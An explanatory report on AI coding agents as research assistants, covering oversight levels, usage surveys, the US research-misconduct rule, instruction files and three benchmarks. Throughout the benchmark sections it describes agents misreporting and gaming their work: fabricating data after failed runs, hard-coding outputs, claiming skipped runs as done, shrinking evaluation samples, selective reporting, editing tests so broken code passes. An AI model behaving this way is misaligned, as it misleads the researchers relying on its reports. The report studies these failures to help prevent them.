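# Using AI coding agents as research assistants: workflow, human oversight and the prevention of false results

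## What a coding agent does in a research project, and what counts as a false result

A coding agent is a language model that runs inside a program that lets it read and edit files, execute commands on a computer and act on the output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. According to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), such systems appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code. Researchers use them for computational work such as cleaning data, running simulations, estimating statistical models, training neural networks and drawing figures. Unlike a chatbot, which returns code for the user to try, a coding agent runs the code itself and then reports what happened, so a researcher who uses the report relies on the agent for both the work and its description.

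### One task from request to report

A language model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, called its context, then appends it and repeats. It becomes an agent through tool calls, which are pieces of text in a fixed format that name an action, such as running a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action, adds the result to the context and returns the context to the model. The harness also stores the permissions the user has granted. This loop continues until the model writes a final answer.

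Suppose a researcher has built a classifier that sorts photographs of leaves by species, and she wants to know which parts of her training recipe matter. She asks a coding agent for an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one part at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. Her recipe combines pretraining on a larger photo collection, augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). She wants five training runs for the full recipe and five for each of the three reduced versions, twenty in all, and a table of each version's average accuracy on 2,000 held-out photographs, which are not used during development.

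The harness first assembles the context from its own standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the request and the project's instruction file. This last is a text file of standing rules, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session; hers might forbid any change to the test photographs. The agent then lists the folder, opens the training script and finds that it has no switch for augmentation. It writes one, runs a single short job to see whether the script crashes, and launches the twenty runs. One of them runs out of memory. The agent halves the batch size and restarts it, which makes that run slightly unlike the other nineteen, and the researcher will learn of this only if the agent mentions it or she reads the log. Finally the agent writes a few lines of code to average the accuracies, fills in the table and reports. Let the correct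 table be this one:

| Version | Mean accuracy over five runs |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 91.2% |
| Without pretraining | 84.0% |
| Without augmentation | 88.5% |
| Without weight decay | 91.0% |

Twenty training logs can easily overflow the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once. When the window fills, the harness summarises or drops earlier material. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), four mathematicians and machine-learning researchers in Berlin, explain in their guide *The Agentic Researcher* that an agent then loses any results it has kept only in the context. Their agents therefore record every experiment in a report file, and reread that file, a to-do list and the version history after each reset. An agent can also save room by starting a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task, such as reading the twenty logs and sending back the accuracies.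 The first agent then relies on the subagent's summary without having read the logs itself.

All of this should happen in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks the agent can reach. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) warns that a badly worded prompt or a reckless agent can permanently damage a computer. He adds that a contained agent has only the data and software that the researcher approved, so it is less likely to bring in spurious information. Outside a sandbox, the main protection is that the harness stops to ask for permission, but Brookings' *The train has left the station* points out that users can switch this off with a single flag.

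Nothing in this loop forces the final report to agree with the files. The model produces the sentence "all twenty runs finished" the same way it produces any other text, and the sentence is true if the context held the right material and the model carried it over correctly. The model also draws each word or fragment from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to a different analysis on another day, as Gunsilius and colleagues note. Nothing carries over from one session to the next except what the model rereads in files.

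### How much of the work the agent takes over

Zimmer and colleagues sort the uses of AI in research into five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | The researcher's job |
|---|---|---|
| 0, classical | Nothing; the researcher uses ordinary software and programming languages | Everything |
| 1, consultant | A chatbot explains concepts, suggests literature and ideas | Asks and evaluates |
| 2, typist | An editor plugin writes code or text but does not run it | Makes the design decisions; accepts, edits or rejects every output |
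| 3, collaborator | A coding agent carries out a described task, runs the code and corrects it | Reviews each result and assigns the next task |
| 4, research associate | An agent runs a loop of experiments for hours or days under a research plan | Sets the direction, steers and audits |

The leaf ablation is a level 3 task. At level 4, the same researcher would give the agent a goal, such as higher accuracy without using more memory, along with her code, her notes and the approaches that had already failed. The agent would ask about scope and metrics and write a plan. Once she approved it, the agent would repeat an eight-step loop: explore, plan, implement, evaluate, analyse, record, commit (save a dated version of the files) and iterate. Zimmer and colleagues describe an agent that worked on a language model's optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training.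 It ran for more than twenty hours without human intervention and produced over 40 documented experiments.

Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in how often a person checks the work; the agent's abilities hardly differ. At level 3 the researcher sees each result before the next task begins, so a mistake wastes only one task. At level 4 she may open a report on 40 experiments in which the last 35 build on an error in the fifth. Zimmer and colleagues therefore include periodic review in level 4, and they leave the rigorous checking needed for a high degree of certainty to the researcher. *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page that Harvard's Kempner Institute provides for its scientists, is more cautious. It recommends agents mostly for single stages with a person steering, and more autonomy only for well-defined, low-stakes tasks.

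The levels don't measure how much the researcher specifies in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that one economist may prescribe the exact estimator and data structure while another asks the agent to "find me something interesting". The second economist can hand over more scientific judgement in ten minutes at level 3 than a researcher does in a day on a tightly planned level 4 project. A single project can also use several levels.

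### Who uses coding agents, and how they check the output

The best figures on use come from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), for which Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. They counted respondents as users if they worked with a command-line coding agent more than once a week and could name the tool. By this definition, 20% were users, although 81% had tried generative AI in their research. The share of users was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, and between 4% and 6% in public health, education and communication. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs were users, and the share among tenured professors was less than half that.

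These numbers are biased in both directions. The invitation offered access to paid Claude accounts, so it probably attracted people who were already curious, and Lyttelton and his co-authors expect that non-respondents use AI less. But the question missed anyone who works with agents only through a desktop application. The survey is also several months old. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026. JetBrains also counted cloud agents and asked later in the year, but neither difference is likely to explain such a large gap. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of some 600 scientists, found that nearly half used AI every day, but it counted AI in any form, not just coding agents.

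How researchers check what they get is less well documented, and the most detailed evidence covers AI tools in general. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a survey conducted in July and August 2025. In each account, a researcher described one programming task and how they judged the result. Most of the tasks were data handling, visualization, debugging, scientific computing or statistics. Researchers reported running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, using automated tests in 3% and having another person review the work in 2%. They may have done more checking than they wrote down, but that less easily explains why their confidence in their checking had no reliable connection with the kind of checking they reported.

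Running the code is also a weaker check for an agent's work than for a chatbot's, because the agent has already run it and repaired whatever crashed. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) found that an agent removed almost all loud failures, in which a script stops or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong value. Barnes observes that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, and that a person may then need days or weeks to become convinced that it is correct.

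### Fabrication, falsification and the federal rule

In the United States, the standard definitions of a false result come from the regulation on research misconduct at 42 CFR Part 93, which covers research that the Public Health Service supports, including work funded by the National Institutes of Health. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (Department of Health and Human Services, 2024) is the current version, and its requirements apply from January 1, 2026. It defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. Research misconduct includes fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but not honest error or differences of opinion.

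Fabrication and falsification could both happen in the leaf project. If all five runs without pretraining crash but the agent still enters 84.1% in the table, a plausible figure that no run produced, the entry is fabricated. If the agent tests the full recipe on only 200 of the 2,000 photographs to save time, gets 93.5% and puts this beside rows that used all 2,000, the table is falsified. Zimmer and colleagues similarly saw an agent change the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation", which gave its method an unfair advantage over the baselines.

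A false record alone is not enough for a finding of misconduct. Under federal regulations (eCFR text as of August 12, 2026), there must also be a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community; the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly; and the institution or HHS must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. HHS defines acting intentionally as acting with the aim of carrying out the act, acting knowingly as acting with awareness of it, and acting recklessly as proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

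These conditions are hard to apply to an agent. HHS defines the respondent, the accused party, as an individual, and its definition of a person includes corporations and other legal entities but not software. An investigator would also have to establish aim, awareness or indifference, and a log of tool calls can't show whether a language model has any of these. Although misconduct is a judgement about a person, "fabrication" and "falsification" are still useful descriptions of what an agent did to a record.

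The word "recklessly" matters most for a researcher who passes on an agent's output, because it makes what she knew and checked more important than who produced the number. Suppose she copies an agent's invented 84.1% into a paper without checking it. She made up nothing herself, but if she knew that agents sometimes report numbers without a source, her conduct comes close to indifference to a known risk on a plain reading of the definition. If she traced the numbers to the logs, examined the code and still missed a silent failure, she has a good claim to honest error.

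The requirement of a significant departure from accepted practice, however, makes misconduct harder to establish. If hardly anyone tests AI-written code or has a colleague review it, as the accounts collected by O'Brien and colleagues suggest, an investigator will have trouble calling the lack of a test a departure. The federal rule therefore sets a minimum standard, and a rather low one while checking remains uncommon. Institutions can apply their own standards to conduct outside the federal definition. The Kempner Institute's standard is simpler and holds researchers responsible for what they publish, however they produced it.

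### Real numbers in the wrong place, unfinished work and selective reporting

Many errors in agents' reports involve no invented numbers. Misattribution means reporting a number that exists in the files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. In the leaf table, for example, the row without augmentation might read 90.3% instead of 88.5%. The same five runs did produce 90.3%, but on the validation photographs, which the researcher uses for tuning. A reader who searches the logs for the figure will find it and may assume the table is correct. Barnes describes a variant in which a correct result becomes outdated. A script in step 2 of a project creates a data file that step 8 uses, and an agent later modifies the script without telling the researcher. The step 8 result was correct when the agent computed it, but it no longer corresponds to the current version of the project.

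An agent can also claim work that it did not complete. For example, it might report that all twenty runs finished and that each row averages five of them, when only seventeen finished, according to the logs. The row without weight decay averages just two runs, with accuracies of 91.3% and 91.5%. The average of 91.4% is calculated correctly, but it puts the reduced version above the full recipe, and five runs would have shown the reverse. Zimmer and colleagues frequently saw a related failure in their early experiments, when agents said they would run a full evaluation and then skipped steps or moved on to something else.

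In selective reporting, the agent tries several analyses or runs and reports the favourable one without mentioning the rest. Every number it reports can be correct and in its proper place. In the leaf table, weight decay made a difference of only 0.2 points. Suppose the agent repeats that comparison at six learning rates (the step size of training) and finds differences of −0.4, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.1 points, which average just under 0.2. It then reports that weight decay improves accuracy by 1.1 points. This omission can amount to falsification under the federal definition, because the record no longer represents the research accurately.

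An agent can produce a misleading result without searching for a flattering answer. Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent that studies how a minimum wage affects employment, looks at teenagers and adults, and reports on teenagers because their response is larger. The agent may describe that analysis truthfully and compute it correctly, but the p-value is still misleading because the agent used the same data to choose the question and to answer it. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. With two independent groups and no true effect in either, an agent that always reports the more significant result will find significance at the 5% level almost 10% of the time (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). A reader who sees only the result for teenagers cannot know there was a second comparison unless the agent or the harness kept a record of it.

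## How false results arise when agents work alone

A benchmark gives many agents the same tasks under the same conditions, so researchers can count errors like those in the leaf project and see what precedes them. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover physics, machine learning and the computational work of US national laboratories. In all three, an agent worked on a research task without human review until it handed in its files.

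### From a failed run to a finished file

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. Each agent received the full text of a paper and a list of required outputs, wrote its own code in a sandbox and saved its numbers in plain data files. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, which provided reliable numbers for comparison.

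The best of the six set-ups, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering what the instructions required and 78% for understanding the method, but only 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent scored above 90% on all four measures in any task. A typical submission included the required files and described the method competently, but its numbers were wrong.

In several tasks the agent had not computed the numbers at all. Qiu and colleagues describe the same path each time:

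1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, which crashes, fails to converge on a stable answer or runs too slowly.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent fills the output file some other way, with a simplified formula, values typed into the script or a curve fitted by hand.
3. The file has the required format and plausible contents, so a reader who sees only the final files will have trouble noticing.

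One of these tasks concerned the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method from condensed-matter physics for calculating the states of a chain of interacting quantum particles. The size of an exact description grows exponentially with the chain's length, so DMRG keeps only the most important states. It builds the chain piece by piece in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along the finished chain to refine the answer. The agent's program appeared to contain all of these parts, but its sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the figures did not use the simulation at all; they calculated exponential decay curves from constants the agent had typed in. The data in several key figures were off by orders of magnitude.

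The task instructions had explicitly prohibited hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents follow such a rule less reliably as they write, debug and rewrite code over a long session, which they call instruction drift. PRBench describes how agents fabricate data but doesn't report how many of the 30 tasks contained fabricated data.

Agents also produced false results while following the intended procedure. In a task on shaping laser pulses, the agent left out one reordering step before a Fourier transform, which moved the reconstructed pulse by 500 femtoseconds and left almost no intensity in the time window of interest. In a nuclear physics task, it replaced a set of coupled equations with a simpler one. The total binding energies were reasonably accurate, but the energies of single particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, where the benchmark allowed an error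 of 0.5 million. Such errors often raise no error message. Qiu and colleagues report that the agents almost never traced a strange output back to its cause, and usually accepted it or, in the worst case, fabricated data. In both the honest mistakes and the fabrication, the agent didn't investigate a result that should have looked wrong.

### The early finding and its denominator

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong et al., May 2025) reported that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. This figure comes from only ten of the benchmark's 201 machine-learning research tasks, which Chen and colleagues picked by hand for the experimental stage and gave to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to their AI judge, the reported results for eight of the ten tasks were based on synthetic or placeholder data. Even if the ten tasks had been a random sample,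 the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 44% to 97%.

A separate analysis of ten tasks gives the finding some support beyond the AI judge. Two AI models looked for faked results in papers by two automated research systems, MLR-Agent and AI Scientist V2, and human annotators verified the evidence. Each system's papers contained faked experimental results in more than half of the tasks.

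Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in the execution logs as in PRBench. The agent ran into an error or a missing software package and generated simulated results instead. In one case, a human reviewer had become suspicious because the paper reported unrealistic values of R², a measure of how well a model fits its data. The logs showed that the experiment had never run successfully.

The prompt for these experiments contained the sentence "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data". It also required scripts that ran without errors, figures that were not empty, comparison tables and a summary of the main findings. It included an instruction to use a smaller subset if a dataset was too large, but none about what to hand in if the experiment could not run at all. An agent in that position could satisfy nearly every line of the prompt by inventing data, while an honest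 report of failure would have left most of the required files empty.

Chen and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the agent prioritizes complete, error-free output and has learned to get around computational obstacles with plausible results. This differs from instruction drift. If drift is the main cause, fabrication should become more common late in long sessions, and repeating the rule should help. If the demand for complete output is the main cause, an agent might also fabricate early in a short session, and accepting a failure report as a valid result would help more. Both explanations come from reading logs after the fact. Neither benchmark ran the same tasks with and without permission to report failure, which would be the most direct test.

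### Fifteen open problems from working scientists

Every task in PRBench had a known answer, unlike the questions in real research. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to grade work on questions that nobody has answered. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, each took one or more of their own papers, proposed follow-up research that to their knowledge was unpublished, and set out the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. The resulting 15 problems cover quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields. Some require a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. In these, the agent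 has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed task description. It had to return a new paper, the code behind it and the execution logs. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and provided substantial hardware, including eight high-end graphics processors for each of the six most demanding problems. Because agents often stopped early, they restarted each one up to five times and had it assess its own workspace, until it judged the submission complete. Nine agents worked on all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions that took an average of about 14 hours each.

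Each problem had two grading rubrics, or lists of specific questions. One covered the scientist's conditions for success and the required files. The other, the integrity rubric, covered anything that would make a submission untrustworthy regardless of its findings. For example, every number in the paper had to trace to a log entry, the agent had to record its method in a dated plan before the decisive runs, and the paper had to disclose any departure from the fixed settings. A submission passed the integrity check only if it passed every item. The task description gave the agents the conditions behind both rubrics in advance.

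By that standard, 114 of the 135 submissions failed and 21 passed. All 21 came from three agents.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers that passed every item (of 15) | Papers that passed at least 90% of items (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
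| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

No submission met all of a scientist's conditions for success. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed the integrity check. In 128 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. These included the dated plan, the training logs for individual runs and the list of attempted work, which a person would need to check the rest.

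### What was wrong with the papers

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity violations into seven categories. Each failing paper falls into more than two of them on average. The right-hand column shows what each category would look like in the leaf project from the previous section.

| Violation | Submissions (of 135) | What it could look like in the leaf project |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code disagree | 90 | The paper describes weight decay, but the script never switches it on |
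| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | The table gives 91.2% and the logs give 90.3% |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | The report claims five runs per version, but only three finished |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | The agent tunes the recipe on the 2,000 test photographs |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | The full recipe trains for twice as long as the reduced versions |
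| Misreported baseline results | 15 | The table understates the accuracy of an older classifier |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | The agent types an accuracy into the plotting script |

Agents rarely committed the plainest form of fabrication, which is presenting a typed-in number as a computed one. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each did so once. In most failing papers, the agent had run real experiments but described them wrongly, by copying a number from the wrong run, keeping a sentence about a method it had since changed, or counting planned runs as finished. A supervisor would miss most of these papers by searching for invented data, but might catch them by comparing the text with the code and logs.

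The three most frequent categories are almost absent for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. It had no mismatch between paper and code, no number that contradicted the evidence, one false claim of completed work and one violation involving held-out data. Since it failed on four papers, the seven categories leave at least two of its failures unexplained. The agent that a researcher would most want to use is therefore the one we know least about.

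### Weak checks, early stops and smaller tasks

Lee and colleagues examined 64 trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, to find out why the submissions fell short. They looked for three behaviours they had chosen beforehand. An AI model proposed examples, three of the researchers checked each one, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The trajectories came from seven agents, which did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

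They found lenient self-verification in 58 of the 64. This means that the agent treats a limited check as proof that a broader requirement holds, or accepts a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings for these families. The agent then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from the launch script, not from the plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied on the same program and repeated the mistake.

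Claude Opus 4.8 declared another paper "verified end to end" and then ran automatic checks for compilation errors, leftover placeholders and outdated phrases, all of which passed. More than 300 steps later, it discovered that a table listed 17 components of a method, while the text gave 27. The earlier checks had missed the mismatch because they tested only whether the document was tidy. The agent found this and other substantive errors only after it read the finished text from beginning to end.

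Insufficient backtracking, which appeared in 34 trajectories, means that the agent recognises it has missed a requirement but documents the shortfall or continues with a weaker solution when it could have tried again. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a new way to predict energies and forces in metals. Its method beat the baseline in one test and lost in another, missed the target for data efficiency and did worse on all three additional metals. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these results and based its paper on them. It failed to complete the assignment, but it didn't report a false result. A researcher can still use a candid report of a method that fell short.

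In 21 trajectories, the agent decided on its own to reduce the scope of the task by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or narrowing the goal. Researchers routinely do this too, but it becomes a problem when the agent still claims the original scope in its final report.

One trajectory shows how all three behaviours can combine. Claude Opus 4.8 had to test a quantum simulation method on four benchmark problems, each with two layouts of the quantum chip. For two of the problems, it skipped the runs on the first layout because they required a lot of computation. It argued that the results had to be identical to those of a simpler method, so its code copied that method's entries into the table. It recorded this decision in its log of attempts. Later it wrote a check that covered only the second layout, but reported a pass for "all 4 benchmarks × both topologies". The argument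 may well be correct, since the agent had confirmed it on the other two problems, but a reader of the summary would think the agent had done the runs it skipped.

The audit can't establish that these behaviours cause integrity failures. Lenient self-verification appeared in 6 of the 12 trajectories from GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the seven agents with any papers that passed the integrity check, and in all 52 trajectories from the other six. That fits a causal link, but a more capable model might do better on both measures. The researchers also fixed the three categories in advance, so they could have missed other causes.

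Giving agents more time doesn't seem to reduce false results. Across the 15 problems, an agent's longer runs passed about the same share of integrity items as its shorter ones (correlation −0.02, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18). Harder problems may take longer, which could hide some benefit of extra time. But a faulty completion check will return the same result however often the agent runs it.

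### How much weight the 114 failures can bear

The grading's strictest rule is that one failed item fails the whole paper. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and an agent's failures are independent. An agent that passes 97.8% of items would then get 64% of its papers through, and one that passes 90.4% would get only 13% through. The actual figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were 73% and 27%. The rule therefore turns moderate differences in care into large differences in pass rates, and it treats a paper with one undisclosed change of settings like a paper full of contradictions. Lee and colleagues call the 114 submissions "not honest", which is too strong for some of the violations the rubric covers.

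Most of the failed submissions would fail even under a looser rule. If meeting 90% of the items were enough, 31 submissions would pass and 104 would still fail, including every paper by the six weakest agents, so those agents' results don't depend on a single harsh item.

The judge is a more serious concern, because GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own, and ranked first. Each submission was graded four times, and an item passed only if at least three gradings passed it. In a test on 52 submissions, all four gradings agreed on the integrity verdict in 86.5% of cases (a second judge was less consistent), so some borderline verdicts could have been different.

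The scientists who had set the problems also each read three of the agents' papers, without knowing which agent had written them. They agreed with the judge on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and on 83% of the major weaknesses that the rubrics covered. But none of their questions dealt with integrity directly, and none of the papers they read came from GPT-6 Astra. The count of 114 therefore lacks the human confirmation that the verdicts on scientific success have. However, many integrity items concern facts, such as whether a number appears in a log, which are easier to grade reliably than scientific merit.

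Finally, the benchmark tests unsupervised agents on whole research projects. The agent decided when it was finished, and nobody compared the plan with the launch script or asked about the skipped runs. Someone who reviewed the work after each stage would have had several chances to catch these errors, but Into the Unknown didn't test supervised agents, so it can't show how many errors a reviewer would catch. Its rates also don't carry over to a small, well-defined job like the leaf ablation, where there is less to get wrong or misreport.

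### Older and newer models

The failure rates in MLR-Bench and Into the Unknown are not directly comparable because the two papers counted different things. In 2025, MLR-Bench found invalid results in 80% of its cases, counting tasks whose results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. In 2026, Into the Unknown failed 84% of its papers, counting any violation of a long list of rules. The similar rates therefore don't show that nothing has improved. Only 2 of the 135 newer papers contained hard-coded results, but that doesn't show that fabrication has almost disappeared, because this category is narrower than the one in MLR-Bench. An agent that claims an experiment it never ran, for example, may fall under false claims of completed work instead. The tasks, judges and harnesses also differed.

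*Into the Unknown* provides better evidence of progress because it gave all the agents the same problems and the same judge. The three strongest agents produced 45 papers, of which 21 passed, while none of the 90 papers from the other six did. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of the integrity items, while Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5%. Favouritism is unlikely to explain this gap, because the judge was an OpenAI model and both of these are Anthropic's. So an agent working alone can now sometimes produce a paper on a hard problem without detectable integrity violations, and a rate measured on Claude 3.7 Sonnet shouldn't be used to describe current agents.

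The evidence for a steady trend is weaker. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, and three recent open-weight models (whose parameters are public) passed no papers. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of 15, with one attempt per paper. If the two were equally reliable, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in seven.

The harness may also explain part of the gap in pass rates. Most of the companies' models ran in their own harnesses, and in PRBench the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% in Codex and 28.5% in another harness. The higher pass rates could come from better debugging, which would leave fewer failed experiments to cover up, or from more honest reporting, which would mean fewer failures were covered up. Only more honest reporting would protect a researcher whose problem is still too hard for the agent.

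## Written rules, and the difference between asking and enforcing

Many of the agents described above broke rules in their instructions, such as the bans on fake data in MLR-Bench and on hard-coded outputs in PRBench. A researcher can respond by writing better rules or by making some violations technically impossible. Enforcement is more reliable, but it works only for rules that a computer can check.

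### How an instruction file reaches the model

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the harness's instructions. The model therefore receives the researcher's rules in the same form as her requests. It usually tries to follow them, but Anthropic calls them "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance.

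Written rules can lose influence as a session grows. At the start, 1,000 words of rules may be most of what the researcher has written. After an afternoon of code, training logs and error messages, the context may hold 100,000 words, and the rules are 1% of it. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "context rot" for a model's tendency to lose track of important details even when they still fit in the context window. It advises researchers to restate critical requirements in long conversations. The advice is based on experience with the tools, and the paper does not measure how quickly a rule loses its effect.

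A rule can also be lost when the context window fills up and the harness summarises the conversation. Claude Code then rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk, so those rules come back in full, but a rule that the researcher only typed into the chat may not survive the summary. Rules in a subfolder's own CLAUDE.md return only when the agent next reads a file in that subfolder. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes how to repeat the most important rules after every summary by using a hook, a script that the harness runs at a set event whether or not the rules are still in the model's context.

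Anthropic recommends keeping instruction files under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less consistently. It also warns that a model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. For example, if a file contains both "never edit the evaluation script" and "fix every script that crashes", the agent might follow either rule when the evaluation script crashes.

### Ten rules and the failures behind them

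Zimmer and colleagues give their agents ten general rules, which they call commandments, in a file named INSTRUCTIONS.md. The agent adds a project-specific part after discussing the task with the researcher, who should read that part carefully because it contains rules the agent wrote for itself.

They followed three principles when drafting the rules. The rules must state every important behaviour explicitly, because agents reliably violate unwritten expectations. Each rule must be falsifiable, so that a person or the agent can tell whether the agent has kept it. "Change exactly one variable per experiment" meets this standard, but "be rigorous" does not. Each rule should also respond to a failure they have observed. Six of the ten rules deal mainly with how the agent organises its work.

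| Rule | What the agent must do | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| I. Never break a promise | Do what it announces | It announced a full evaluation, then skipped steps |
| IV. Complete all autonomous work before reporting | Finish everything that needs no user input, then report once | It kept asking whether to continue and dropped ideas as too slow to implement |
| V. Make it work before moving on | Treat a crash as a bug to fix | It ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale", when the cause was an unnecessary matrix |
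| VI. One variable per experiment | Change one thing at a time | It combined a successful change with a new idea, so nobody could tell which one helped |
| VII. Evaluate in tiers | Test for crashes, try a small subset, then run the full evaluation | It could waste time on full evaluations or discard good ideas after toy runs |
| VIII. Bound your expectations | Work out the largest possible improvement first | It reported a small gain as a success without knowing how much was possible |

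Rule II prohibits manipulating evaluations. The agent must not change metrics, test sets, fixed settings or the definition of the problem, hard-code results, or select favourable random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run). The rule came from the failure described earlier, in which the number of evaluation samples was reduced. That change is hard to catch because it looks like a reasonable way to save time. Rule VII even tells the agent to use small subsets for early tests, but using the same reduced sample for the final table is falsification. Bridgeford and colleagues describe a similar problem in software tests, where agents often change the test or insert made-up input values so that broken code passes.

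Rule III forbids invented citations. Before adding a reference, the agent must find the source and confirm its exact title, full author list, year, venue and identifier. If it can't find the source, it must not guess. Zimmer and colleagues justify this rule by citing a well-known weakness of language models, not an incident of their own. The check establishes that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. Home Economics' *Claude Code for Research* describes a stricter rule that requires a web address and a verbatim quotation for every factual claim, so that a person or a simple script can look for the quotation on the page. Its author, a housing-market analyst, has found no fabrication that got past this rule in about 80 research briefings, but this is his own count and he sells advice on using Claude Code. A genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out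 a qualification in the next sentence.

Rule IX requires the agent to record every experiment, including failures, in its own subsection of the report, with the goal, hypothesis, method, files and lines changed, results, analysis and next steps. Zimmer and colleagues add that if something is not in the report, "it did not happen". This stops the agent from relying on a result it wrongly believes it has obtained. A complete record also exposes selective reporting. In the leaf project, the researcher would see all six learning rates at which the agent had compared weight decay, including those at which weight decay looked useless. But the agent writes the record, so if it leaves out five of the six comparisons, the report will look just as complete. A hook that logs every launch of the training script would reveal the omissions.

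Rule X instructs the agent to verify before claiming. The agent must assume it is wrong, write scripts that try to disprove its claims, and grade each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified. Zimmer and colleagues give the example of a derivation that loses a factor of two but still gives plausible results. Suppose an agent states that n photographs form n(n − 1) different pairs. For four photographs the formula gives 12, but a script that lists the pairs finds 6, and the agent discovers that it counted every pair twice.

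This test works because the listing doesn't use the formula. The rule protects much less when the agent builds the test from its own earlier work, as Claude Fable 5 did when it took its list of planned experiments from an incomplete launch script. "Verified" is informative only if the agent also names the check and explains what result would have made the check fail.

### Finishing before reporting

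Rule IV addresses the tendency of agents to stop work unnecessarily. Zimmer and colleagues found that agents frequently stopped to ask for permission even though the plan listed many more experiments, and Lee and colleagues had to restart their agents, which often stopped early. An agent that asks a question at midnight may leave expensive processors idle until morning. Agents may also reject an idea because the code "would take too long to implement", when they could write it in less than a minute.

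But each question also gives the researcher a chance to notice a mistake, and an agent that reports only once gives her only one chance. The rule exempts tasks that need user input, but it leaves the agent to decide which tasks those are. In the leaf project, the agent halved the batch size after one run ran out of memory. It probably saw this as a technical repair, and rule V would encourage it to make the repair and continue. But the researcher might have wanted to restart all twenty runs with the smaller batch to keep the comparison fair.

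Rules IV and V may also increase the pressure to produce complete results, which Chen and colleagues suspect is a cause of fabrication. Rule IX reduces this pressure by making a recorded failure an acceptable outcome. An additional rule for projects with heavy computation requires the agent to try several ways of saving memory, such as processing a network's layers one at a time, before it reports that a method needs too much memory.

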